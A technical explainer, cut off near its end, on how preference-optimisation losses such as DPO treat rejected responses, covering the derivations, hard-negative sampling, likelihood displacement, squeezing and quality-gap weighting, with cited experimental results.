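# Weighting Rejected Responses by Quality in Preference Optimisation

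## How preference losses use rejected responses

Preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons between responses. For each prompt, the training data contain two or more responses and a judgement of which is better, and training makes the better response more probable relative to the others. Developers apply it after the model has learned to predict text and imitate example answers. They use it for qualities that people recognise more easily than they can specify, such as tone or the careful handling of dangerous requests. The response that wins a comparison is called the chosen response, and one that loses is called a rejected response. Papers also call rejected responses dispreferred, losing or negative.

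Rejected responses vary considerably. One may contain a single wrong date, another may be gibberish, and a third may be something the model being trained would never have written. The most common training losses use only the fact that each was rejected. Since 2024, several research groups have proposed weighting or sampling rejected responses according to their quality, rank or probability. Their proposals modify a standard loss, usually Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which is based on a much older statistical model of how people compare things.

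### Preference data

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes an influential early method, used to train OpenAI's InstructGPT models. Human labelers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four responses yield six comparisons and nine yield 36. Ranking a list saves labour, since the labeler reads the prompt only once.

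Human preference judgments are noisy. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) had earlier reported significant disagreement even between labelers who understood the task in much the same way, and noted that pairs of similar outputs in particular have no unambiguous right answer. Methods that emphasise rejected responses close in quality to the preferred one therefore risk emphasising unreliable labels.

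Most popular datasets for DPO-style training now use models as judges. Usually, a frontier model rates the outputs of other models, and its ratings determine the winner and the loser (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). UltraFeedback was the first prominent dataset of this type. Model judges and human raters can also give each response a numerical quality score instead of only picking a winner. In *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024), for example, a ranking model compares every pair among eight responses to a prompt, and each response's score is its average probability of winning. DPO uses such scores only to determine which response won.

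### Reward models and the Bradley-Terry model

A reward model turns comparisons into scores. It is usually a language model in which an output of one number takes the place of the final, word-predicting layer. The network reads a prompt x and a response y and returns a reward r(x, y). To train it on verdicts, one needs a rule that connects scores with the chance of winning, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

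$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability. Two responses with equal rewards are each preferred half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change it. Training minimises −log σ(r chosen − r rejected), which is small when the model gives the chosen response a clearly higher reward than the rejected one.

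In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model then grades fresh responses from the language model in training. That language model is the policy, written π: a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to earn more reward, with a penalty for drifting away from a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model. The objective for a prompt x is

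$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The constant β controls how strongly the objective penalises this difference.

### Deriving the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to pursue the same objective without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The derivation begins with the policy that maximises the objective above. Define Z(x) as the sum, over all possible responses, of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β). Dividing the objective by −β and regrouping the terms turns the problem into the minimisation of

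$$\mathrm{KL}\!\left(\pi \,\Big\|\, \tfrac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\right) - \log Z(x)$$

The second term does not depend on the policy, and the first reaches its minimum of zero when its two distributions are the same. The best policy is therefore

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This formula is of little direct use, because nobody can sum over every possible response to find Z(x). But one can solve it for the reward:

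$$r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The awkward term β log Z(x) is the same for both responses and cancels. What remains of the reward is the implicit reward, written s:

$$s(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

where π_θ is the policy in training and θ stands for its parameters. Putting s into the Bradley-Terry model and taking the negative logarithm gives the DPO loss for one pair, with chosen response y_c and rejected response y_r:

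$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(s(y_c) - s(y_r)\big)$$

The implicit reward measures how far the policy has raised or lowered the probability of a response since training began. It is easy to confuse with a quality score, but a response whose probability has not changed has an implicit reward of zero, however good or bad it is.

### The weight already present in DPO

How strongly does one pair pull on the policy? The answer lies in the gradient, the direction and size of the change that a training step makes. Write u for the difference s(y_c) − s(y_r). The derivative of −log σ(u) with respect to u is −(1 − σ(u)), which equals −σ(−u). Let g(y) be the gradient of log π_θ(y|x), the log-probability of a response under the policy. The reference model is frozen, so the gradient of u is β times the difference between g(y_c) and g(y_r). Together:

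$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\underbrace{\sigma\big(s(y_r) - s(y_c)\big)}_{\text{factor}}\,\big(g(y_c) - g(y_r)\big)$$

Each training step goes against the gradient, so it raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, both in proportion to the factor. The factor is the probability that the Bradley-Terry model, applied to the implicit rewards, assigns to the rejected response being preferred. At the first step, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a factor of 0.5. Later, the factor is above 0.5 for pairs in which the rejected response has the higher implicit reward. When the chosen response's implicit reward is higher by 4, the factor is 0.018 and the pair has little effect on training. Rafailov and colleagues found that without the factor, the model's output could degenerate.

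Lambert writes that DPO gives every preference pair equal weight. This is true of the loss, which is a plain average over the dataset. The gradients are unequal, but only because of the policy's current error, and the formula contains no quality score.

The loss also depends only on the difference between the two implicit rewards, so it can fall while both responses become less probable, provided the rejected response's probability falls by a larger factor. According to Lambert, this happens often in DPO training, the lost probability may move to responses that the training data never addressed, and the effects are not yet well understood.

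### An example with four responses

The following example illustrates the factor, and later sections reuse it. A prompt has one chosen response, Y, and three rejected responses. A is a near miss, B is mediocre and C is useless.

| Response | Quality score | Implicit reward s | DPO factor in a pair with Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y (chosen) | 1.0 | 0.2 | – |
| A | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.525 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.450 |
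| C | 0.0 | −0.5 | 0.332 |

The factors are σ(0.3 − 0.2), σ(0.0 − 0.2) and σ(−0.5 − 0.2). With β = 0.1, the setting in Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), *HPS*, an implicit reward of 0.2 means that the policy gives Y about 7.4 times the probability it had under the reference model. A is about 20 times as probable as it was under the reference model, and C has less than a hundredth of its reference probability.

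The pair of Y and A has the largest factor because the policy wrongly ranks A above Y. Its factor is about 1.6 times that of the pair of Y and C, though the size of each pair's update also depends on its log-probability gradients. The factors don't depend on how the rater scored the rejected responses, so it is a coincidence that the largest one belongs to the pair with the best rejected response. If the rater had scored A at 0.0 and C at 0.8, all three factors would be unchanged. If the policy had drifted towards C, giving it an implicit reward of 0.3, the pair of Y and C would have a factor of 0.525, even though C is useless.

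### Lists of responses and the Plackett-Luce model

Pairs leave part of a ranking unused if the developer keeps only one winner and one loser per prompt. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to a whole ranking. It treats the ranking as a series of choices: the best response out of all of them, then the best of those that remain, and so on down the list. For responses numbered from best to worst,

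$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_n \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} \frac{e^{r(x,y_j)}}{\sum_{k=j}^{n} e^{r(x,y_k)}}$$

With two responses, this reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. With implicit rewards in place of r, the negative logarithm of the ranking's probability is the listwise DPO loss. In the example, the policy picks Y first with probability 0.292, then A from the remaining three with probability 0.457, then B over C with probability 0.622. The product is 0.083, so the loss is 2.49.

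In this loss, the rejected response A is a loser in the first choice and the winner in the second. The first choice pushes A's implicit reward down with a strength of 0.323 and the second pushes it up with 0.543, so a training step pushes it up on balance. That is reasonable if A is a decent answer, but a poor result if A is only the least harmful of several harmful answers. Zou and colleagues raise this objection to the Plackett-Luce loss. They also point out how much compute it takes, since every response in the list has to pass through the model. Lambert notes that practitioners use this version of DPO far less than the pairwise one.

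A full ranking doesn't bring quality into the loss either. Liu and colleagues give the example of two lists with scores of (0.99, 0.50, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.50, 0.49). The first list contains an excellent answer and a very poor one, while the three answers in the second are nearly equal. The standard losses treat both lists the same way because the order is the same.

### Responses from other models, and importance sampling

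Responses also differ in which model wrote them. On-policy data are responses from the current version of the model being trained. Off-policy data come from other models or from earlier versions of the same one, so a model's own responses become off-policy as training changes it. Off-policy data are cheaper because a developer can collect them once and reuse them. In *WPO*, Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained a model on about 63,000 UltraFeedback pairs whose responses came from systems such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. They argue that pairs far from what the current policy would write are less informative, but that DPO still gives them full weight.

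Researchers disagree about how much it matters which model writes the responses. Work around Tülu 3, an open model released in November 2024, indicated that some responses should come from the model being trained. Two later open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, were trained on chosen responses from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and rejected responses from a 0.6-billion-parameter one. Lambert reports that this work supports a rival theory, Delta Learning, that the difference between the chosen and rejected responses matters more than which models wrote them.

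Statistics has a standard tool for data that come from the wrong distribution. Importance sampling estimates an average under one distribution p from samples of another distribution q, by weighting each sample with the ratio of the two probabilities:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[f(y)\big] = \sum_y q(y)\,\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,f(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,f(y)\right]$$

In a case with two possible responses, one short and one long, f is 2 for the short one and 12 for the long one. The policy p writes the short response 90% of the time, so the true average of f is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 12 = 3. The data come from a model q that writes each response half the time, so their unweighted average is 7. The weights are 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for the short response and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for the long one. The weighted average is 0.5 × 1.8 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 12 = 3, which equals the true average.

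The identity holds only if q can produce every response that p can produce and for which f is not zero. Estimates based on it are also unreliable in small samples when the two distributions differ greatly. If q produced the short response only 1% of the time, that response's weight would be 90, and a few samples would dominate the estimate.

### Where a weight can go

A weight outside the logarithm multiplies the whole loss of a pair, as in the method of Zhou and colleagues. Zou and colleagues instead put the weight inside the logarithm, on the term for a single rejected response, where it acts as a margin by which the chosen response has to lead the rejected one.

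## Why some rejected responses teach more than others

The literature describes four properties that developers can use to weight a rejected response: how close it is in quality to the chosen one, how probable it is under the current policy, how reliable its label is, and how much harm it could do. Papers often merge several of these under words such as "hard" or "informative", but a response that deserves a large weight by one property may deserve almost none by another.

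### Four properties of a rejected response

A comparison is more specific when the two responses are close in quality. Suppose that the near miss A from the earlier example differs from the chosen response Y only in one wrong date. Training on that pair mostly teaches the policy about the date. The useless answer C differs from Y in so many ways that the pair gives little indication of which ones mattered. But avoiding a near miss also improves quality less, because writing A instead of Y loses only 0.2 points, compared with a full point for C.

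The less often the current policy would write a response, the less there is to gain from suppressing it. If the policy writes B in one answer out of twenty, suppressing B can improve at most one answer in twenty. If it would write C once in a billion answers, suppressing C makes no noticeable difference to users, but the update still changes parameters that other responses depend on. Quality scores don't measure how often the policy would write a response. A small model may make the same absurd arithmetic mistake in half its answers and never produce the near misses that a larger model writes.

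The label may also be wrong, especially in a close comparison. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a rater prefers the worse of two responses 5% of the time if their true rewards differ by 3, and 48% of the time if they differ by 0.1. At DPO's first step, every pair's gradient is scaled by 0.5, so a wrong label gets as much weight as a right one. Averaged over many raters, the net weight favouring the better response is 0.5 minus the share of wrong labels, which is 0.45 for the gap of 3 and 0.025 for the gap of 0.1. Weighting the closer pair ten times as heavily multiplies this net weight by ten, but it also multiplies the effect of every wrong label by ten. A near miss whose label is noise therefore looks valuable by its quality score but teaches almost nothing. Close pairs are not always noisy, however. A proof with one wrong sign is very close to a correct proof, and a careful reader can identify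 the faulty one with certainty.

Harm makes a response worse to produce, but a single quality score can hide it. Clear, accurate instructions for a crime may score well for helpfulness, while a harmless but garbled recipe scores badly. Zou and colleagues treat harm as a separate reason to make a response less likely. They object that a pairwise loss that uses only the best and worst responses in a list ignores the harmful ones in between. Still, if the policy already gives a harmful response almost no probability, there is little probability left to remove.

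### The hard-negative argument

The argument for emphasising near misses comes from contrastive learning, in which a model learns to represent inputs as points, called embeddings, so that similar inputs lie close together. A training example consists of an anchor, a positive that belongs with it, and one or more negatives that do not. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, trained a face-recognition system at Google on such triplets. The positive was another picture of the same person and the negative a picture of someone else. With d for the squared distance between two embeddings, the loss for one triplet is

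$$\max\big(0,\; d(\text{anchor}, \text{positive}) - d(\text{anchor}, \text{negative}) + \alpha\big)$$

The margin α was 0.2. If the positive lies at distance 0.3 and the negative at 1.5, the loss and gradient are both zero, so the model learns nothing from the computation used on that triplet. A negative at distance 0.4 gives a loss of 0.1 and a useful update.

Schroff and colleagues recommended "semi-hard" negatives rather than the hardest ones. Semi-hard negatives lie farther from the anchor than the positive does but still within the margin, which in the example above means at distances between 0.3 and 0.5. Mislabelled and badly photographed faces would dominate the hardest examples in the whole training set. Even within a batch, choosing the hardest negatives could make the model collapse early in training, mapping every face to the same point.

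Robinson, Chuang and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples*, extended the idea to data without class labels. They start from two principles: a negative should truly belong to a different class from the anchor, and the most useful negatives are those that the current embedding places close to it. They sample negatives x⁻ for an anchor x from

$$q(x^-) \propto e^{\kappa f(x)^\top f(x^-)}\, p(x^-), \quad \text{given that } x^- \text{ belongs to another class}$$

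Here f is the embedding, p is the ordinary frequency of x⁻ in the data, and κ sets the hardness. (The original symbol is β, which has another meaning in DPO.) At κ = 0, only the class condition remains. At higher values, a negative whose similarity to the anchor is greater by 1 becomes e^κ times as likely. The method can only approximate the class condition because the class labels are missing.

With 510 negatives per image, hard sampling raised accuracy over the SimCLR baseline by 7.3 points on the STL10 image dataset and by 3 points on CIFAR100. On CIFAR10, a small gain disappeared as the number of negatives grew. Raising κ further did not always help. Robinson and colleagues explain this by suggesting that the negatives closest to an anchor are also the most likely to share its class. When they used true class labels to pick the positives, which also made the correction for false negatives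 accurate, accuracy rose with κ until it levelled off. *Supervised Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples* (2022) therefore uses class labels to remove the false negatives before selecting the close ones.

The evidence from text was weaker. Hard sampling matched or beat the plain baseline on five of six sentence-classification tasks, but matched or beat both baselines on only three. Those runs also lacked the correction for false negatives, which caused numerical problems.

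### Whether the argument carries over to text generation

Both image methods define hardness by what the model currently gets wrong. The nearest counterpart in preference training is the implicit reward, which DPO's factor already uses to give more weight to pairs that the policy ranks wrongly. Zou and colleagues instead define hardness by closeness in reward, because they consider it impractical to get good sentence embeddings for generated responses. But a rater's score does not show whether the policy confuses the two answers. The complaint about wasted computation also applies less strongly here, since DPO's factor never reaches zero.

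Preference labels are also less certain than identity labels in face recognition. A photograph of another person is a true negative however alike the two people look, whereas a rejected response has no fixed class and is a negative only because it lost a comparison, which may have been judged wrongly. The warning in *FaceNet* about mislabelled faces therefore applies more strongly to preference data.

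Training against a rejected response can also lower the probability of a similar chosen response, because the model represents the two in similar ways. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied this fall in the chosen response's probability during DPO training in *Unintentional Unalignment* and called it likelihood displacement. In their simplest experiment, which used a single prompt and one-word responses, training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and the probability of "Yes" rose. The model represents "No" and "Never" similarly, and the difference between their representations, which DPO reinforces, can point towards words unrelated or opposite to both.

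For longer responses, their analysis produces a similarity measure, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. At each position in a response, the model computes a vector from which it predicts the next token. Let H_c be the sum of these vectors over the chosen response and H_r the sum over the rejected one. Then

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_c, H_r \rangle - \lVert H_c \rVert^2$$

A higher CHES score means that the chosen and rejected responses are more similar. Razin and colleagues ranked UltraFeedback pairs by this score, took sets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and trained a model on each set separately. Training on sets with higher scores reduced the probability of the chosen responses more, while training on sets with low scores increased it. Neither the number of edits separating two responses nor the similarity of their final vectors predicted these changes.

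These results are direct evidence against choosing rejected responses by embedding similarity, as Robinson and colleagues did with images. The evidence against choosing them by closeness in quality is less direct, because two equally good answers can use different words and arguments, and a long rejected response tends to have a high CHES score whatever its quality.

In a second experiment, most rejected responses had some of the four properties but not others, and training made the model less likely to refuse unsafe prompts. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote two responses to each unsafe prompt. Refusals counted as better than compliance, and a reward model broke ties. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Most rejected responses were therefore harmless, close in quality to the chosen one and typical of what the policy wrote. Their labels meant little, since breaking the ties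 at random gave similar results. After DPO training, Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the fall. A weight that favoured closeness in quality would have given more influence to the pairs of two refusals.

### The case for large quality gaps

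Some developers do the opposite and pair the best available response with the worst. Labels for these pairs are more reliable, and the difference in quality matters more. Razin and colleagues also recommend sufficiently distinct pairs, but they judge distinctness by a low CHES score, which is not the same as a wide quality gap.

The weakness of this approach is that very bad responses are often ones the policy would almost never write. Pushing down their probability has a side effect that researchers call squeezing. Suppose a model gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.0999 and 0.0001, and training pushes down the third. The gradient lowers the third token's score by almost one unit and raises the other two scores in proportion to their probabilities, by 0.9 and 0.0999 units. The gap between the first and second tokens widens, even though the third had almost no probability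 to lose. Once two long responses diverge, their later tokens follow different text, so nothing in the chosen response directly balances the push against the rejected one.

DPO's factor offers limited protection. Answer C in the earlier example has less than a hundredth of its original probability, yet its factor is 0.332, about two thirds of the starting value. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a paper on models that process both images and text, attributes squeezing to easy negatives like this one, whose contribution to the gradient stays large and noisy even when the loss is small. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that squeezing weakened when an earlier training stage raised the probability of the rejected responses before DPO lowered it.

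A wide gap need not mean an improbable response. A developer can sample many answers from the policy itself and reject the worst.

### An ideal distribution for rejected responses

In *Differential Information*, Won, Lee and colleagues (2025) address the dispute by fixing a target policy π* and deriving the distribution of rejected responses that would make DPO arrive at it. They assume that chosen responses come from the reference model, which is roughly true if the developer has first fine-tuned that model on the chosen responses. They also assume that rejected responses come from a separate distribution π_rej, that every response has nonzero probability under each distribution, and that the dataset is large enough to cover all responses.

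Take two responses a and b, one from each source. Either a came from the reference model and b from π_rej, or the reverse. The probability that a is the chosen one is

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,\pi_{\text{rej}}(b)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,\pi_{\text{rej}}(b) + \pi_{\text{ref}}(b)\,\pi_{\text{rej}}(a)} = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{rej}}(a)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}{\pi_{\text{rej}}(b)}\right)$$

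DPO fits these probabilities with σ(s(a) − s(b)). The fit is exact at the target policy only if log(π_ref/π_rej) equals β log(π*/π_ref) up to a constant. Solving for π_rej gives

$$\pi_{\text{rej}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\big[\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big]^{-\beta}$$

The ideal rejected responses are thus the reference model's own responses, with a tilt towards those that the target policy would write less often. An invented case with three possible responses illustrates the size of the tilt:

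| Response | Reference model | Target policy | Ideal rejected, β = 1 | Ideal rejected, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 20% | 50% | 5.0% | 17.7% |
| Fair | 50% | 40% | 38.9% | 49.7% |
| Bad | 30% | 10% | 56.1% | 32.6% |

At β = 0.1, the ideal rejected responses are almost a random sample from the reference model. When the good response is paired with the bad one, it is preferred only 55% of the time. These weak labels are enough because a small β turns a slight preference into a large change in probability. If the good response were preferred 99% of the time, an exact fit would multiply its odds against the bad one by about 10²⁰, far beyond the target.

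The formula can also be written in terms of reward. If π* is the best policy for a reward r under the RLHF objective with the same β, then π_rej is proportional to π_ref(y)e^(−r(y)). Relative to how often the reference model writes it, a response whose reward is lower by 1 should appear about 2.7 times as often among the rejected ones. This does not fully support either side of the dispute. Worse responses should make up a larger share of the rejected ones, but text that the reference model would never write should make up almost none. Favouring low-reward responses also conflicts with the loss of Zou and colleagues, which emphasises near misses. However, their chosen response is the best of a ranked list, which breaks the formula's assumption about where chosen responses come from.

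A developer cannot apply the formula directly, because π* is what training is supposed to find. Most datasets also violate the formula's assumptions, since a judge picks the winner and bad responses seldom beat good ones. Won and colleagues confirmed the theory in a synthetic setting with 32 possible responses. They built the rejected distribution to match the formula, and DPO came closer to the target than four other losses did. Their experiments with language models compare losses and reward formulas, so they don't test whether choosing rejected responses this way works better in practice than choosing near misses or much worse responses.

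### How the rejected response can dominate the loss

DPO's loss for a pair falls as the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's rises. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, point out that this ratio grows without limit as the rejected probability approaches zero, whatever happens to the chosen response, provided it keeps some probability. Differentiating the loss with respect to the two probabilities gives

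$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \pi(y_c)} = -\frac{\beta\,\sigma(s(y_r)-s(y_c))}{\pi(y_c)}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \pi(y_r)} = \frac{\beta\,\sigma(s(y_r)-s(y_c))}{\pi(y_r)}$$

If the chosen response starts at a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one at 0.1, the loss is four times as steep in the rejected response's probability as in the chosen one's. If the rejected response then falls to 0.001 while the chosen one stays at 0.4, the loss is 400 times as steep. At β = 0.1, the sigmoid factor in DPO's gradient drops only from 0.5 to 0.39 over the same change.

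This argument needs a qualification, because training adjusts parameters and the log-probabilities of the two responses enter DPO's gradient with equal strength. If the model were a table with a separate score for every response, each step on a single pair would raise the chosen response's probability. The loss allows that probability to fall, but whether it does depends on the parameters that responses share. The similarity analysis of Razin and colleagues examines this dependence. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also traces the fall to updates against rejected responses.

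Cho and colleagues trained a model with half a billion parameters on 1% of UltraFeedback for 100 passes. The probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both fell, the rejected one faster, so probability must have moved to responses outside the pair. The measurement does not identify those responses, and training for so many passes on so little data exaggerates the effect.

Cho and colleagues propose Bounded DPO, which replaces the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture of the trained and reference models' probabilities, λπ_θ + (1 − λ)π_ref. The mixture can never fall below (1 − λ)π_ref, so driving the rejected response's probability to zero lowers the loss by only a limited amount. As long as the loss on a single pair keeps falling, the chosen response also keeps at least a fraction 1 − λ of its original probability. On IFEval, a test of instruction-following,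 Bounded DPO with λ = 0.5 scored 27.15 against DPO's 25.25, and 74.28 against 72.73 with a seven-billion-parameter model. Cho and colleagues ran each configuration once, so differences of this size are suggestive at best.

A fall in the probability of chosen responses is not always a defect. Won and colleagues argue that general instruction-following requires the policy to spread its probability over more responses, which takes some away from the chosen ones. They tested a variant of DPO that forces the chosen probability up. When they trained Gemma-2-9B on the Magpie-Pro dataset, the variant won 24.9% of comparisons on the Arena-Hard benchmark, against 33.8% to 36.7% for ordinary DPO, though it did better on factual question-answering. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that learning from rejected responses may help explain why DPO generalises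 better than imitating good answers alone.

### When a heavier weight does harm

A weight multiplies the side effects of an update along with its benefits. Suppose one step on a pair of similar answers lowers the chosen answer's log-probability by 0.01. With an outside weight of five, the same step lowers it by about 0.05. The gap between the two answers may widen, as the developer intended, while both lose probability to other responses. If the label is wrong, the heavier weight pushes the policy further from the better answer. If the rejected answer is already very improbable, most of the added effect is squeezing.

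Lighter weights can guard against some of this. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) argues that lowering the probability of rejected responses is harmless in itself until they become extremely improbable, and proposes weakening the push only at that point. This rule would have had little effect at the start of the refusal experiment, because the model had just written the rejected responses itself, so they were not yet extremely improbable.

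## Multiplying the pairwise loss by a quality gap

The simplest way to use quality scores in training is to multiply each pair's loss by a weight that grows with the difference between the two scores. With q for the quality score and w for the weighting function, the loss for one pair becomes

$$L = -\,w\big(q(y_c)-q(y_r)\big)\,\log\sigma\big(s(y_c)-s(y_r)\big)$$

In reward-model training, the reward r replaces the implicit reward s. The weight doesn't depend on the policy, so it multiplies the pair's whole gradient, on top of the factor that DPO already applies. A pair with a weight of 3 contributes as much as three copies with a weight of 1. The unweighted loss is a maximum-likelihood fit, as Lambert explains, and each verdict counts as one observation. A weight of 3 therefore treats a single verdict as three independent verdicts that agree. LiPO also multiplies pair losses, but its weights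 account for each response's rank in a list.

### Graded comparisons in reward models

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) introduced this loss for reward models under the name scaled Bradley-Terry. For most prompts, three to five annotators compared two responses and rated the winner slightly better, better or much better, corresponding to weights of 1, 2 and 3. The researchers averaged the three most similar grades for each pair. They dropped pairs on which annotators disagreed widely or had no clear preference on average, leaving 7,118 pairs.

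They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with each loss and tested it on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons with known winners. The scaled loss scored 92.7 and the unweighted loss 91.5. When training started from a model that had already learned to predict helpfulness ratings, the scores were 93.7 and 92.7. In the first pair of runs, the scaled loss did better on difficult chat comparisons (83.5 against 80.3) and safety (93.2 against 90.5), but worse on reasoning (96.0 against 97.9). The researchers used RewardBench scores to choose the learning rate and checkpoint for each loss, so this selection may account for part of the roughly one-point differences in overall score.

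Wang and colleagues suggest that the scaled loss is more robust to annotation errors, because annotators make more mistakes when the preference is slight. They didn't test this directly, but cleaning the labels mattered about as much as weighting them. Putting pairs with wide disagreement back into the training data lowered the score from 93.7 to 92.7. The source of the gaps may matter too. When the pairs and gaps came from separate ratings of each response, the scaled loss reached 92.9, below the 93.0 of the model it started from, but that model had already learned from the same ratings.

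The advantage was much less clear when Wang and colleagues applied the same weights to DPO. Scaled DPO scored 41.0 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and ordinary DPO scored 40.4, with standard errors of about 1.7. On Arena-Hard, they scored 52.9 and 52.8, both below the 55.7 the model scored before training. Scaled DPO also scored higher on MT-Bench, 8.74 to 8.66, but the researchers had used that benchmark to choose checkpoints.

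Hugging Face's *INF Outcome Reward Model*, the model card for the reward model INF-ORM, describes steeper weights. GPT-4o graded the gaps in a public dataset of about 80,000 pairs on the same three-step scale, and the developers changed the weights from 1, 2 and 3 to 1, 3 and 10. If the three grades were equally common, this would raise the share of the total weight on "much better" pairs from 50% to 71%. INF-ORM scored 95.1 and led the RewardBench leaderboard in December 2024. The developers credit the steeper weights with better performance but give no scores comparing the two sets of weights. They also enlarged the part of the network that produces the score and averaged two trained models, which had scored 94.3 and 94.4 separately, so the contribution of the weights is unknown. NVIDIA continued to use the scaled loss in a later reward model, according to *Llama 3.3 Nemotron 70B Reward*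 (2025), a page from the hosting company Featherless.

### When a weight changes the optimum

Suppose that raters prefer response a to response b with probability p. Let the weight be w_a when a wins and w_b when b wins, and write u for s(a) − s(b). Averaged over many raters, the loss for this pair is

$$-\,p\,w_a \log\sigma(u) \;-\; (1-p)\,w_b \log\sigma(-u)$$

Its derivative with respect to u is −p w_a σ(−u) + (1 − p) w_b σ(u). Setting the derivative to zero and replacing σ(−u) with 1 − σ(u) gives

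$$\sigma(u) = \frac{p\,w_a}{p\,w_a + (1-p)\,w_b}$$

If the weight is positive and the same whichever response wins, it cancels, and the optimum is σ(u) = p, as it is without weights. A weight based on the size of the difference between two fixed scores has this property. It makes the loss steeper around its minimum without moving the minimum. If one response always wins, p is 1 and the loss has no finite minimum with or without weights, so the weight affects only how quickly the gap widens.

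A flexible model can reach the optimum for every pair at once only if the true preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. If raters prefer A to B 70% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, Bradley-Terry implies that they prefer A to C about 84% of the time. If the actual figure is 99%, no set of scores fits all three pairs. The weights then influence which pairs the model fits best, however much data there is.

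When the preferences do follow Bradley-Terry, a weight of this kind can make a difference only through the practical limits of training:

- **Limited capacity.** Take a reward model that can judge responses only by length. Raters prefer the longer response in 80% of wide-gap pairs and 30% of narrow-gap pairs, and the two kinds are equally common. Without weights, the model predicts that the longer response wins 55% of the time. With a weight of 3 on the wide-gap pairs, it predicts 67.5%. A model that could recognise both kinds of pair would predict 80% and 30% in either case.
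- **Finite data.** Uneven weights make an average depend on fewer observations. With equal numbers of pairs at weights 1, 3 and 10 and equal noise in each, the random error is as large as if 41% of the data were missing. Weighting can still pay off if the lightly weighted pairs are much noisier than the others.
- **Early stopping.** Heavily weighted pairs have more influence on the first updates. Wang and colleagues trained their Bradley-Terry models for a single pass over the data, because further passes led to overfitting.

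A weight that depends on which response won changes the optimum. If a is truly preferred to b with probability 0.6, and the weight is 2 when a wins and 1 when b wins, the target becomes 1.2/(1.2 + 0.4) = 0.75. In DPO with β = 0.1, this raises the ratio of a's probability to b's from about 58 times its value under the reference model to about 59,000 times.

Weights like these arise when raters also report how strongly they prefer a response. If 60% of raters call a slightly better, with a weight of 1, and 40% call b much better, with a weight of 3, the target for a falls from 0.6 to 0.33, so the model is trained to favour b even though most raters chose a. A developer may want strong preferences to count for more, but the trained model then no longer predicts how often people prefer each response.

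### Exact rewards in routing problems

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, applied gap weights outside language modelling. One of their tasks is the orienteering problem, in which a traveller with a limited distance budget chooses which locations to visit to collect the largest total prize. A neural network builds a route one location at a time, so routes take the place of responses. A computer can calculate the prize for any route exactly, so the comparisons contain no rater noise. The weight for a pair is

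$$w = 1 + \lambda\,\frac{\text{reward gap}}{\text{average gap in the batch}}$$

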